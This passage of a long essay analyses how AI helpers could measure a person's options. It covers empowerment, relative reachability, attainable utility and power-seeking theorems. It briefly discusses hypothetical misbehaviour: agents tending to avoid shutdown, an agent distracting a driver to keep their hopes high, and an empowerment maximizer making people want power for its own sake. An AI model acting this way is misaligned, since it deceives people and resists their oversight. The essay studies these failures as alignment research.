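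Sen's examples show that counting options doesn't measure how good a person's opportunities are. They don't show that quality belongs in the measure of freedom itself, since someone could record the number of options and their quality separately. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that even a clearly worse option increases the value of having a choice.

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, shows how hard it is to combine Sen's point with the no-choice axiom. Suppose that a person may be able to buy insurance, go without it, or get it for free. A reasonable person could prefer either of the first two to the other, but anyone reasonable prefers free insurance to both. The contradiction arises in four steps:

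1. Adding the two worse options to free insurance doesn't improve the person's freedom of choice, and it doesn't reduce it either. Free insurance alone therefore offers freedom of choice as good as all three options together.
2. All three options together offer freedom of choice at least as good as the choice between buying insurance and going without.
3. The choice between buying and going without offers better freedom of choice than having to buy.
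4. Free insurance alone must therefore offer better freedom of choice than having to buy, although neither situation involves any choice.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. It can still be useful, because more options tend to help people get what they want, and a designer who wants a useful assistant needs only this usefulness. But an option's usefulness depends on how likely someone is to want it, so the designer has to make some assumption about what people want.

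Foster describes a way to make this assumption explicit. Suppose a person doesn't yet know which of several preference orders they will have when they choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible order a probability and ranking menus by how well the person can expect to do. If every order is possible and equally likely, this approach can reduce to counting. Counting therefore makes an assumption about what people want, namely that they are as likely to want any item on the list as any other. With 256 lamp patterns and 15 telephone calls listed separately, this implies a 94% chance that the person's favorite is a lamp pattern.

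To link effective empowerment to a person's expected reward, Myers and colleagues similarly assumed that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. That may be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the person. But whether the spread is even depends on how the states are listed, and a different list can change the odds assigned to a goal.

### Similar options

A more modest correction is to consider how different the options are, but not how good they are. In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu added a relation that specifies which options are similar. They divided each menu into the smallest possible number of groups of mutually similar options, and ranked menus by the number of groups. A menu of a blue car and a train then ranks above a menu of a blue car and a red car, because it has two groups instead of one.

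The table applies this rule to the broken lamp panel and the dead phone, and shows how many groups of outcomes each repair would make available.

| Which outcomes count as similar | Lamp panel | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 16 |
| Lamp patterns that differ in one lamp | 128 | 16 |
| All lamp patterns with at least one lamp lit | 2 | 16 |
| All patterns with a lamp lit, and all calls | 2 | 2 |

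The third row gives the result most people would want, but only because someone decided that calls to different people are dissimilar and that most lighting patterns are alike. The rule also ignores degrees of difference. A bus is more like a train than like a sandwich, but the relation records only whether two things are similar.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe allowed for degrees in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They describe options by their attributes and give each attribute a weight:

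diversity of a menu = sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one option has

Suppose that being a car and being a train each have a weight of 3, and that each individual option has an additional weight of 1. The two cars together score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while the blue car and the train score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. Pure counting is the special case in which the categories have no weight and all individual options have the same weight.

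This formula is closely related to the goal sets of Heitzig and Potham, because an attribute corresponds to the set of outcomes that have it, and a goal is also a set of outcomes. If every attribute has a weight of 1, the person can reach outcomes with certainty, and the discount is negligible, then the diversity of the reachable outcomes equals the number of attainable goals, and individual power is the logarithm of that number. A goal set therefore lists the differences that count as diversity, which explains why splitting one walk into five had such a large effect.

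Measuring the diversity of options avoids ranking them from good to bad, but it still requires a way to classify them. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker wrote that someone free to be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone free to be a pitcher or a shortstop (another baseball position). Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, points out that "pitcher" and "poet" start with the same letter, while "shortstop" starts with a different one. Classified by first letter, pitcher and shortstop would be the more diverse pair, but nobody classifies jobs this way because nobody's practical interests depend on it. In biology, there may be objective reasons to prefer one classification to another, but Garnett sees none for human action.

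He also explains that this dependence on values may be fairly mild because people with opposed moral views often agree about which options are similar. Two people can agree that a contraceptive and an abortion differ more than two packets of the same contraceptive, while disagreeing completely about which of these options are valuable. A designer who relies on common judgments of similarity therefore takes sides less often than one who ranks the options by merit, although someone with unusual interests may still lose out.

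### Carter's case for a neutral measure

The best defense of counting begins with people's ignorance about what will turn out to be valuable. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing from freedom's "non-specific value", which it has regardless of what it is used for. Garnett reviews several reasons for believing in non-specific value: a government may be wrong about which options are worthwhile, society learns from people who try things that others consider pointless, and acting on one's own judgment is part of a good life. Weighting options by their apparent importance undermines these benefits, because it favors whatever the person setting the weights already approves of.

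Carter then needs a way to tell actions apart without asking which ones matter, so he defines an action physically, as an event at a particular place and time. Drinking a Chianti and savoring its bouquet are one action under two descriptions, so they count once. He divides space and time into equal units and measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person could bring about.

He also counts combinations of actions instead of single actions. If the penalty for breaking a law is prison, for example, someone can break the law and can spend next month at home, but may be unable to do both. The law therefore reduces freedom even though it doesn't physically prevent any single act.

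With equal units, a designer can't describe the garden in finer detail without doing the same to the kitchen. This would prevent them from favoring a neighbor by splitting that neighbor's walk into five, as they could with a list of goals. But finer units still add more options for some things than for others. Halving the width of the squares in a floor grid gives each movable object four times as many possible positions, or 2 more bits, so a wheelchair gains 2 bits while a hundred loose buttons gain 200 in total.

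### Washing powder, wine and physics

Carter argued that a physical measure would also account for diversity, at least approximately. He compared a shop that sells 21 brands of washing powder with one that sells 7. The first brand gives a person the option of washing clothes, and everything that follows from it. Later brands add little except the option of taking a different box from the shelf. Twenty-one brands should therefore add much less than three times as much freedom as seven.

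The philosopher Matthew Kramer found a conflict between this argument and Carter's decision to count combinations. "Buy the first brand and wash the clothes" and "buy the second brand and wash the clothes" are separate combinations, so washing clothes is counted again with every new brand. Carter accepted that his formula might be at fault. The lamp panel in the house got its 8 bits from the same multiplication.

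Garnett adds a counterexample that would still hold if Carter corrected the formula. One restaurant offers fifty different kinds of wine, and another fifty bottles of merlot. The first list is clearly more diverse, but choosing from either has much the same physical effects. To rule out differences later in life, Garnett imagines prisoners choosing a last drink before execution. The example shows that a measure of physical extent can fail to capture a difference people care about, however finely it tracks movement.

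The economist Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2003 when he asked, "But why privilege physics?" A biologist or an artist would describe changes in the world differently, and Sugden saw no neutral way to choose between these descriptions. Any measure has to rely on assumptions about what people might reasonably want, so it will be biased against those who want something nobody expected, the people the argument from ignorance was supposed to protect.

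Carter replied in 2015 that Sugden had confused the reasons for using a physical measure with what the measure implies. Carter's reasons do depend on values, such as autonomy and progress. But the measure doesn't imply that one way of life is better than another, and this is the neutrality he claims for it. He continued to defend a non-evaluative conception of freedom in *Freedom Without Trimmings* (2022).

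Garnett thinks this reply slightly misreads Sugden, who was asking for a measure that stays neutral between all conceivable ways of life, but agrees with Carter on the main point. Anyone who values room for individuality already has something fairly definite in mind, and can use their reasons for valuing it to argue about which measure captures it best. Sugden's objection is then a reason to compare measures rather than a proof that measurement is impossible.

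This is a good answer for a government that has to be neutral between its citizens' main disagreements. But it still requires judgment in choosing a measure, and it makes the result depend on arguments about why freedom matters. Garnett's own proposal combines the value of particular freedoms, their variety and their number. Garnett keeps number in the measure because judgments of variety may be biased. How much weight number should get depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which Garnett leaves to philosophical debate. A helper built on this proposal would need all three weights before it could choose between the lamp panel and the phone.

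### Reachable states and broken vases

AI safety researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase, because its reward doesn't mention vases. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a general penalty for such damage, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything worth protecting.

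Their penalty compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, b. In the version they recommend, the baseline is what the state would have been if the agent had done nothing at its last step. The reachability R(x; y) measures how well the agent could get from state x to state y, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z in the set S:

d(s; b) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max( R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

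The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. It will therefore walk around a vase if the detour reduces its task reward only slightly, but it can still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Relative reachability tracks which states an agent can reach, while empowerment in a deterministic world measures only how many. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which the belt then destroys. Some states become unreachable and others become reachable, so empowerment could stay the same. Relative reachability still penalizes the loss because it does not offset it with the gain. A similar rule could stop a helper from trading the person's phone for a better lamp panel, but it would have to apply to the states the person can reach, whereas the original rule measures those the agent can reach.

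The formula still gives every state the same weight. Suppose the state records only whether a vase is intact or broken. The agent can reach both states from the intact vase but only one from the broken vase, so the formula scores breaking it as a loss of 1/2. Now suppose the state also records how the pieces lie, and the agent can put them into 99 arrangements. Breaking the vase now removes 1 of 100 reachable states, a loss of 0.01. Recording the debris in more detail makes the formula treat the vase as almost worthless, even though the agent still cannot repair it.

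Krakovna and colleagues tested their relative reachability penalty in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could either move the box somewhere recoverable or trap it in a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, treated both moves as equally bad, and the agent trapped the box. With relative reachability, it took the safer path. They compared several baselines and penalties but always gave the states equal weight, so the experiments support comparing reachable states but do not show which states to include.

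In their discussion of future work, they suggest using a set of representative states, because comparing all pairs of states is impractical outside small grids. They also acknowledge that people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and propose adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. With these weights, a method meant to avoid listing valuable things would depend on judgments about which states are valuable.

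### Turner's argument about impact

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that people consider an event a big deal because it changes their ability to get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility. He argued that research on side effects had begun with the wrong question. Researchers wanted to know which events have a large impact, but they instead asked how different two states of the world are, which is easier to answer.

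Turner's examples include losing one's keys, failing an important exam, being locked in a room and losing one's sight. Locking a door moves a bolt only a few centimeters but can ruin the day of the person inside, while a rearrangement of distant stars can be physically enormous and affect nobody's plans. Turner also mentions existential crises, in which someone's picture of the world changes and they may feel that everything is different, although the world outside is the same. That feeling would be strange if impact were mainly about the state of the world. He agrees that something physical has to differ for an event to matter, but he denies that every physical difference matters.

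According to Turner's notes to the essay, almost any description works as long as it can represent what the person cares about. A description that puts everything into a single state fails this test, but extra detail does no harm. If someone wants to sit in the garden and doesn't care which path they take, dividing the garden into five paths leaves their attainable utility unchanged.

One reader, Ricardo Meneghin, thought that a useful agent would already represent the world in a way that fits human intuition, since it has no reason to track the air molecules it moves. Human beings would feature prominently in its model, so a measure of change in that model would give them weight. This may be true of air molecules, but the lamp panel shows that an agent can have good reasons to model something in detail even when the person has no interest in it.

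Kaj Sotala supported Turner with an account of where people's categories come from. Someone who wants to spend a pile of money treats all the places within easy reach as similar. Moving the money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to them, because both are out of reach. In Sotala's legal example, American landowners traditionally owned the space above their land without limit, which caused no trouble until aircraft arrived. Congress then made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The distinction between low and high airspace became important because people wanted to fly. If Sotala is right, a description reflects past aims, and a helper that keeps it fixed may miss what a new invention makes important.

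Another commenter, johnswentworth, pointed out that people can care about things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, a machine could protect either their belief that they can please ghosts or their actual ability to do so. The first rewards deception, and it isn't clear what the second would mean. Turner agreed that an agent could exploit beliefs. For example, it could distract a person who would soon realize they were driving toward a cliff, which would keep their estimate of their prospects high. He said his formal definitions weren't yet precise enough to serve directly as an objective.

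### From impact to a person's options

Part of Turner's argument doesn't count against empowerment, because empowerment measures what a person can still bring about, not the distance between two states. Locking the person in a room lowers their empowerment, even if the bolt moves only slightly. If distant stars move and the person can do nothing about them, their empowerment stays the same. In these cases, counting options gives the same result as measuring attainable utility.

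The rest of the argument does carry over. Two outcomes can differ physically, in a way the person fully controls, without the difference affecting anything they want. Empowerment counts such a difference as another option, while attainable utility ignores it because both outcomes satisfy the person's aims equally well. A description that is too coarse can distort both measures, but one that is too fine distorts only empowerment.

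Attainable utility has this advantage because it starts from an account of what the person wants. A designer without such an account can average over many possible reward functions. Attainable utility preservation does this when it penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. But Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this measure becomes a version of relative reachability if the set contains one reward function for each state. Extra detail in the state description then adds reward functions to the set, so the measure again depends on how states are described.

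In the discussion of Turner's essay, the commenter riceissa argued that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values to recognize a high impact, and wondered what the theory would add once researchers had solved that problem. Turner replied that the theory describes why things matter to people and doesn't specify what to build. Matthew Barnett answered that a penalty can tolerate more error than a goal, because a penalty based on slightly wrong reward functions may still protect the right ones, while an agent that fully pursues a slightly wrong goal may cause disaster. He cited a finding that attainable utility preservation tends to keep the correct goal achievable even when it isn't among the reward functions the penalty uses.

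That tolerance may not extend to a helper that maximizes options. Turner notes that attainable utility preservation is meant to keep an agent from obstructing people, not to make it actively empower them. An agent under this penalty has no reason to seek out useless options, whereas a maximizing helper looks for whatever adds most to the score. In the example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the maximizing helper frees the useless toggles and blocks every real goal. An agent that only had to avoid reducing the person's options could leave both the toggles and the goals alone.

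## When a change of description changes what the helper does

A helper doesn't have to know which differences matter to someone if it can clear that person's path without any tradeoff, but it usually does if it has time for only one of two repairs. A few short proofs show when the helper needs this knowledge. They all compare situations by their empowerment, using the same description for every action the helper considers.

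### What merging outcomes does to the score

Let Y be the outcome under a fine description and Z the outcome under a coarser one that merges some of the fine outcomes. Anyone who knows Y can work out Z, so Y contains everything that Z reveals about the person's action, A, and possibly more:

I(A; Y) = I(A; Z) + I(A; Y | Z)

The last term is the extra information in Y for someone who already knows Z. Information is never negative, so I(A; Z) can't exceed I(A; Y). This is the data processing inequality. It holds for every mixture of actions, including the best one, so a coarser description never raises empowerment. Nor does it raise effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual mixture.

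The last term also limits how far the score can fall. If the coarser description merges at most k outcomes into one, someone who knows Z is unsure between at most k possibilities, an uncertainty of at most log2 k bits. Merging therefore lowers a situation's score by no more than log2 k bits and never raises it, so a situation that scores more than log2 k bits above another still scores higher after the merging.

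In the house where the helper could unlock a door, repair a panel of eight lamps or fix a phone, repairing the panel gives 7 bits more empowerment than unlocking the door when all 256 lamp patterns count. A description that records only how many lamps are lit merges at most 70 patterns into one (the ways to light four of the eight lamps). This can reduce the panel's lead by at most 6.1 bits, so the panel stays ahead of the door. Merging all 256 patterns can reduce the lead by 8 bits, and doing so puts the door first.

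Even the finest description cannot raise the score above the information in the actions. I(A; Y) equals H(A) − H(A | Y), so it is at most H(A). A person with b possible actions at each of T steps can choose among b^T sequences, so the ceiling is T log2 b bits. With four actions and five steps, that is 10 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the same ceiling for a version of empowerment in which the person can react to events along the way.

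Adding random detail to the state description, such as the raindrops on a window, usually doesn't raise the empowerment score. Recording a further variable, N, adds I(A; N | Y) to the score, which is zero if N has no connection with the person's actions or with anything else in the record.

Noise that explains a result is an exception. A lamp that does the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten gives a person 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the description also records whether the fault occurred, empowerment rises to 1 bit because the fault and the lamp together reveal the switch setting, even though the person can't light the lamp any more reliably.

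### Help that takes nothing away

Some comparisons between the helper's actions have the same result under every description. In a world without chance, this happens if the person can reach every situation after the helper does x that they could have reached after y, with situations described in full detail. Whatever a description merges, each record available after y is also available after x, so x scores at least as well as y. The same holds with chance if, for everything the person could do after y, they can do something after x that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, because they can then copy whichever mixture of actions was best after y.

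A helper can decide to unlock a door without settling whether the garden behind it counts as one place or five, provided the person can lock the door again within the horizon. Describing the garden in more detail can increase the gain in empowerment but can't turn it into a loss.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because a full description includes the obstacle. Suppose the helper drags away a heavy box that the person can't push back. Every situation the person could reach before had the box in its old place, so none of them is reachable now. A description that records the person's position only while the box is in its old place would penalize the helper for this. Nobody would choose that description, and moving the box is safe under any description that distinguishes the person's positions in the same way wherever the box is.

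A theorem that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021 handles such cases by relabeling states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a simplified form of it. Power here means how well an agent could expect to do from a state, averaged over the reward functions it might have. State A offers at least as many options as state B if A's possible futures contain a copy of B's after the names of some states are swapped. "In the kitchen, with the box moved" can then stand in for "in the kitchen, with the box in the way". The theorem implies that at least as many ways of shuffling rewards between states give A more power than B as give it less. This covers more cases than strict inclusion, but the guarantee is weaker. It concerns most assignments of reward to the listed states rather than every description.

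Effective empowerment lacks even the strict guarantee. Suppose a person spends each evening in one of two rooms, choosing them equally often, so empowerment and effective empowerment are both 1 bit. The helper unlocks the garden, and the person now goes there every evening. Empowerment rises to 1.58 bits because there are three options, but effective empowerment at that choice falls to zero because the person's behavior is predictable. Under any description, a helper that considered only that choice would have a reason to lock the garden again.

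### Why a description can reverse any trade-off

Now suppose that each of two helper actions, x and y, lets the person reach an outcome that the other doesn't. Let u be an outcome they can reach only after x, and take a description with just two records, "u" and "anything else". After y the person can reach only "anything else", so y scores zero. After x they can reach both records, provided at least one outcome besides u is available, so x scores 1 bit. A description built the same way around an outcome that only y opens would rank y first.

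The proof works only if each action leaves open at least two outcomes, because a situation with a single outcome scores zero under every description. An example is the state in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* where every action leads to the same place. In a world with chance, the proof requires one event whose probability the person can influence after x but not after y, and another whose probability they can influence after y but not after x. With three or more candidate actions, the proof works for any action that leaves open an outcome that none of the others does.

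All three repairs in the house meet these conditions. The helper repairs the phone first if the description records only whether the person is talking to the doctor, and the door first if it records only whether they are in the garden.

The lead can be much larger than 1 bit, because a description can keep apart the outcomes that only one action makes reachable and merge all the others. The lamp panel makes 1,020 combinations of room and lamp pattern reachable that unlocking the door doesn't, so a description can give the panel 10 bits and the door zero. Unlocking the door makes only four places reachable that the panel doesn't, so its largest possible lead is 2.3 bits to zero.

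The proof doesn't show that a sensible designer would choose the description that causes the reversal. A household robot with only two records would be useless. If designers agree on a description except for whether to merge groups of at most k outcomes, their disagreement can't reverse a lead of more than log2 k bits. But in the house, descriptions that an engineer might choose do reverse the ranking. Position alone, a camera image, and position with calls each put a different repair first.

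### A record of everything the person does

If the state description is fine enough, the helper has no preference between situations. Suppose the state includes a complete log of the person's actions, and the same b actions are always available. Then H(A | Y) is zero, because the actions can be read from the log, and empowerment equals its maximum, T log2 b, in every situation.

For example, a person who can do any of ten things each minute has 199 bits of empowerment over an hour, whether in an open garden or a locked cupboard. The helper gains nothing by unlocking the cupboard, because each sequence of actions inside it already leaves a different log. Salge and colleagues described the same effect for an agent in their maze that senses its own past actions.

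In an online exchange about Turner's measure of power, one participant pointed out that adding a log turns the world into a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. If the rewards of different states are independent of each other, all states then have equal power, even though the log affects nothing else. The measure's defender agreed, but replied that the original goals still exist in the new world and don't depend on the log, so the best actions for achieving them are the same as before.

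This is a good reply for a measure that averages over reward functions, because a designer can choose reward functions that ignore the log. Empowerment has no reward functions, so its designer has to leave the log out of the state description.

A detailed record may contain such a log even though nobody would add one deliberately. A security camera films every gesture, and at the level of air molecules even a wave of the hand leaves a trace. The result holds only if the same actions remain available, so the helper still has a reason to prevent an injury that would leave the person unable to move. When the available actions stay the same, a very fine description makes the helper indifferent between a garden and a cupboard. So does a very coarse one, since a description with only one possible record gives every situation zero bits. The helper can prefer the garden or the cupboard only under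 a description of intermediate detail.

Under effective empowerment, a full log makes the helper worse than indifferent, because the score then equals the unpredictability of the person's behavior. If two doors look alike and the person has to guess which is the bathroom, the choice is worth 1 bit. Labeling the doors reduces that to zero, because the person then always picks the right one.

### The goals behind a guarantee

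Myers and colleagues, whose method learns an embedding and rewards the helper for effective empowerment, offer a mathematical reason to expect that this will serve people's goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, they prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment added up over time, β measures how reliably the person chooses actions that serve their goals, and e is about 2.718. J is the person's expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. A helper that raises E therefore raises the minimum possible value of J. The guarantee works in only one direction, so the person who goes to the garden every evening may have a high reward with little effective empowerment.

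The proof has two main steps. First, today's action helps predict the distant future mainly because it is evidence of what the person wants, and the same wants will keep guiding them. The information that actions carry about distant situations is therefore at most the information they carry about the reward function. Second, an imperfectly reliable person acts very differently under different reward functions only if a lot of reward is at stake. This limits the information that actions carry about the reward function to at most ((β / e) × J)².

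One assumption is that every state has some chance of occurring eventually. The proof uses it to conclude that the starting point stops mattering in the long run. This assumption excludes worlds where a person can lose something for good. The other assumption (Assumption 3.1 in the paper) is that the possible reward functions are uniformly distributed over the listed states. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the person divides one unit of weight among n states, and every division is equally likely.

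This second assumption depends on the list. No state is special, so each of the n states has the same expected weight, and the weights add up to 1. The expected weight of each is therefore 1/n. If someone splits one state into m, the list has n + m − 1 states, each with an expected weight of 1/(n + m − 1). The m pieces together now have

m / (n + m − 1)

Suppose the list has ten states and one of them is "at home, with the lamps on or off". Its expected share is 10%. Splitting it into five states raises that share to 36%, and splitting it into 256 lamp patterns raises it to 97%. By the same symmetry, these figures are also the chance that the state the person wants most is an at-home state.

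Myers and colleagues suggest that the distribution could represent a designer's beliefs about one person, a set of skills, or a population of people with different aims. If it represents a population, 97% of its members would prefer some particular lamp pattern to anything else on the list, which is not true of any real population. The theorem holds for every list, but its guarantee applies to a different imaginary population for each one.

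According to the paper's appendix, the argument also works for other distributions if the designer adds "a correction term" that favors the states more likely to matter. The designer can easily correct for the splitting by using a Dirichlet distribution, in which each state has a positive parameter and its expected share is that parameter divided by the sum of them all. The uniform distribution is the case where every parameter is 1. If each of the m pieces has the parameter 1/m instead, the parameters add up to n, and the pieces together have an expected share of 1/n, as before. But the designer has to know which states are pieces of the same thing.

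### Telling outcomes apart and counting each one once

Designers decide which outcomes are distinct and also that each distinct outcome counts equally. These two choices are easy to confuse. In Heitzig and Potham's theory, the axiom of neutrality makes the equal counting explicit. Myers and colleagues introduce it through the uniform distribution. It is harder to see in empowerment, where it results from taking the maximum. When outcomes don't depend on chance, the mixture of actions that achieves the maximum makes all reachable outcomes equally likely.

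Unequal weights can cancel some of the effects of splitting. For example, a person might have four attainable goals, one of which is a walk in the garden. If someone splits that goal into five walks but gives each a weight of 1/5, the total weight stays at four and the person's power stays at 2 bits.

But suppose four of the five paths flood. The garden now contributes only 1/5, so the total falls to 3.2 and power to 1.68 bits, even though a person who just wanted a walk has lost nothing. To get this right, the helper has to treat the five walks as a single goal that any path satisfies. Adding weights therefore doesn't remove the need to decide which outcomes are distinct. The weights are still needed after that decision, because two people may agree that calling the doctor and calling the florist are different but disagree about how much each call matters.

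*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) proposes a way to assess such decisions. Ordinary empowerment takes the agent's representation as fixed, so it can be large even if the agent's model lacks a relation that a particular goal requires. The paper therefore measures the effects of editing the representation. In what it calls the grounded version, an effect counts only if it changes which goals are achievable. This gives a designer a reason to add phone calls to a description that lacks them. The grounded version also requires an account of goals, which the original formula for empowerment was meant to avoid.

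### Cannell's argument from shared means

Almost any long-term plan goes better with health, money, knowledge and allies. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals need many of the same means. In his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell uses this idea to argue that a powerful AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. He reasons that the best plans for most reasonable goals become more alike as the planning horizon grows, so a helper that maximizes a person's long-run empowerment would do nearly what it would do if it knew their goals.

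Cannell adds that human values change in ways nobody can predict. A helper that accounted for this uncertainty would assign probability to a wide range of things people may come to want, and empowerment would suit such broad uncertainty. The "almost" in the title allows for a learned model of people's wishes in the short term, where goals differ most.

If Cannell is right, the choice of description may matter much less than the house example suggests. Suppose the horizon is a week instead of an evening. With a working phone, the person can call a locksmith and an electrician, and so gain every option the other two repairs would have given, as well as the ability to make other calls. Because the phone serves all these purposes, repairing it is at least as good as repairing the door or the panel under any description, and the helper no longer has to trade some options for others.

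A longer horizon can also remove the preference. If the person could walk to a neighbor's house and borrow a phone, they could arrange the remaining repairs no matter which one the helper did. All three repairs would then score the same, as every cell of Salge and colleagues' maze does over a hundred steps. A helper with a long enough horizon would be indifferent to any problem the person could eventually fix, however inconvenient.

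Some mistakes grow with the horizon. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a board of seven useless toggles scores 5.3 bits higher than access to four real goals over three steps. Over 100 steps, the toggles score 300 bits and the goals 8.6. A person pursuing one of four goals never needs more than 2 bits of control, whatever the horizon, and any control beyond that raises the score without serving any of the four. Cannell could fairly answer that in real environments, control over one thing usually helps with others, which is plausible for money but less so for lamp patterns.

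Cannell also has to choose a description. The essay rejects the original definition of empowerment, which is based on the agent's senses, because a mirror would give an agent a lot of control over what it sees. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would do the same. Cannell prefers to use the states that the AI's own world model predicts. But a uniform belief about what people may want has to be defined over some list of states, and a more detailed model produces a different list. The uniform distribution used by Myers and colleagues has the same problem.

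### What the theorems on convergence count

Turner and colleagues' theorem, one of the main formal arguments for instrumental convergence, also depends on counting states. Thorstad shows this by altering one of their examples. An agent can enter one of two rooms, each with a few connected states, or shut down, a single state it cannot leave. The rooms offer more possible futures, so under most assignments of reward the agent avoids shutdown.

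Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. These states might all be harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in either room, and the same theorem implies that agents tend to enter Dreamland.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then engineers could make a dangerous agent harmless by offering it a Dreamland. The defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the new states are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the argument from counting. For a helper, the equivalent of Dreamland is a sealed room with an enormous lamp panel.

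The objection weakens the theorem as support for Cannell, but not the everyday observation that health and money are useful. That observation rests on experience of what people want, which counting states doesn't provide. Thorstad adds that usefulness is a limited guide to action. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. Similarly, a helper can't infer that a person wants more of a useful thing at the expense of something else they value.

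### Saving and spending

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the essay that he had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. People learn the word "empowerment" from ordinary examples of humans helping humans, and these examples don't determine what it means for a turtle or in a very different future. Byrnes therefore proposed that researchers write down the formula themselves and teach it to the AI with many worked examples. Even with the formula settled, someone would still have to decide what counts as a distinct outcome for a turtle.

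Byrnes also doubted that a successful empowerment maximizer would be good for people. He argued that its goal would be for people to accumulate resources without ever spending them, and to want to do so. Cannell had argued that the values furthest from empowerment are most likely to drift. Byrnes replied that those values determine what kind of future people end up with, so how they drift matters a great deal.

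In another comment, Charlie Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some of it collects in a nearby pond, and some joins a river that reaches the ocean. Steiner's objection to the ocean is that so many rivers lead to it that the water no longer shows where it began. An AI that only wanted a person to be powerful would not care what the power was for. It would oppose using the power, since that might use it up, and would prefer to make everyone want power for its own sake.

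Cannell answered that such an AI would have no reason to change anyone's long-term goals and would give people power over the AI itself. On this view, saving and spending conflict only because people care more about the near future than a long-run maximizer does. A designer could shorten the AI's horizon to match theirs, or use learned human values for short-term choices.

Another commenter cited the copilot that Du and colleagues trained for Lunar Lander, which hovered instead of landing when its empowerment bonus had too much weight. Cannell blamed the game's short horizon, arguing that landing safely would preserve the most options if fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years of life ahead.

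Cannell is right about the lander, because a craft that keeps hovering eventually falls. Other commitments don't preserve options even in the long run. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then have far fewer places to go on vacation, and say that an assistant shouldn't stand in the way. The child also lets the couple do new things, such as teach a daughter to swim. Even over a fifty-year horizon, neither life contains all the options of the other, so one description favors having the child and another favors the vacations.

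### Free favors and choices between favors

Much everyday help, like the opened door, adds options without removing any. Each repair in the house does this, compared with doing nothing. Du and colleagues' robot, which could open four doors, also faced no trade-off. If opening a door carries no penalty and the person can close it again, opening all four is at least as good as any other choice under every state description.

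The difficulty begins when the helper has to choose between favors. The three repairs compete only because there is time for one. A faster helper could do all three, and the description would then affect only the order. Greater ability therefore removes some trade-offs, but not those that come from the favor itself. Booking a flight uses money, and cooking the last eggs for dinner means there are none for breakfast. Clearing out a cupboard removes papers the person might have wanted. Tasks like these close off some outcomes even when the alternative is to do nothing, and they are a large part of what people ask an assistant to do.

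Some useful help doesn't raise a person's empowerment score. Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain strings of bits, if they knew which ones. Empowerment is calculated as if the person will make the best possible use of their actions, so that money counts as almost within reach. For the same reason, giving someone the code to a locked door adds nothing to their score, because they could already have pressed the right keys. Cannell suggests counting only what the person could realistically work out, which would give the code its proper value.

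In a small simulated world, a helper could check which kind of choice it faces by comparing the sets of states the person can reach after each of the helper's possible actions. If one set includes all the others, the helper can act without settling which differences matter. When it has to choose between the doctor and the garden, or between the eggs tonight and the eggs tomorrow, neither set includes the other, so the comparison doesn't settle the choice.

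## Evidence on whether controllable differences are the ones people care about

If people cared about most of the differences they could control, a helper choosing between the phone and the garden could use almost any detailed state description and seldom choose badly. Few experiments directly test whether people do. Most of the evidence comes from skill discovery, where researchers train agents to make their behaviors distinguishable by their outcomes. These agents work alone and have no task, but they maximize nearly the same quantity as an empowerment-based helper, and researchers have run them with more than one state description.

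### What a robot learns from its full state

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots in this way. At the start of each episode, the robot receives the number of a randomly chosen skill and keeps it until the end. A discriminator network guesses the number from the robot's state. With N skills, the robot's reward at each step is

log2 (probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill) − log2 (1/N)

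With 16 skills, the robot earns 4 bits when the discriminator identifies the skill correctly and with certainty, and nothing when the discriminator's guess is no better than chance. The robot also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. This pushes the skills apart, because the discriminator can recognize an erratic skill only if the states it visits are well separated from those of the other skills. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the method can be seen as maximizing the empowerment of an agent whose actions are the skills.

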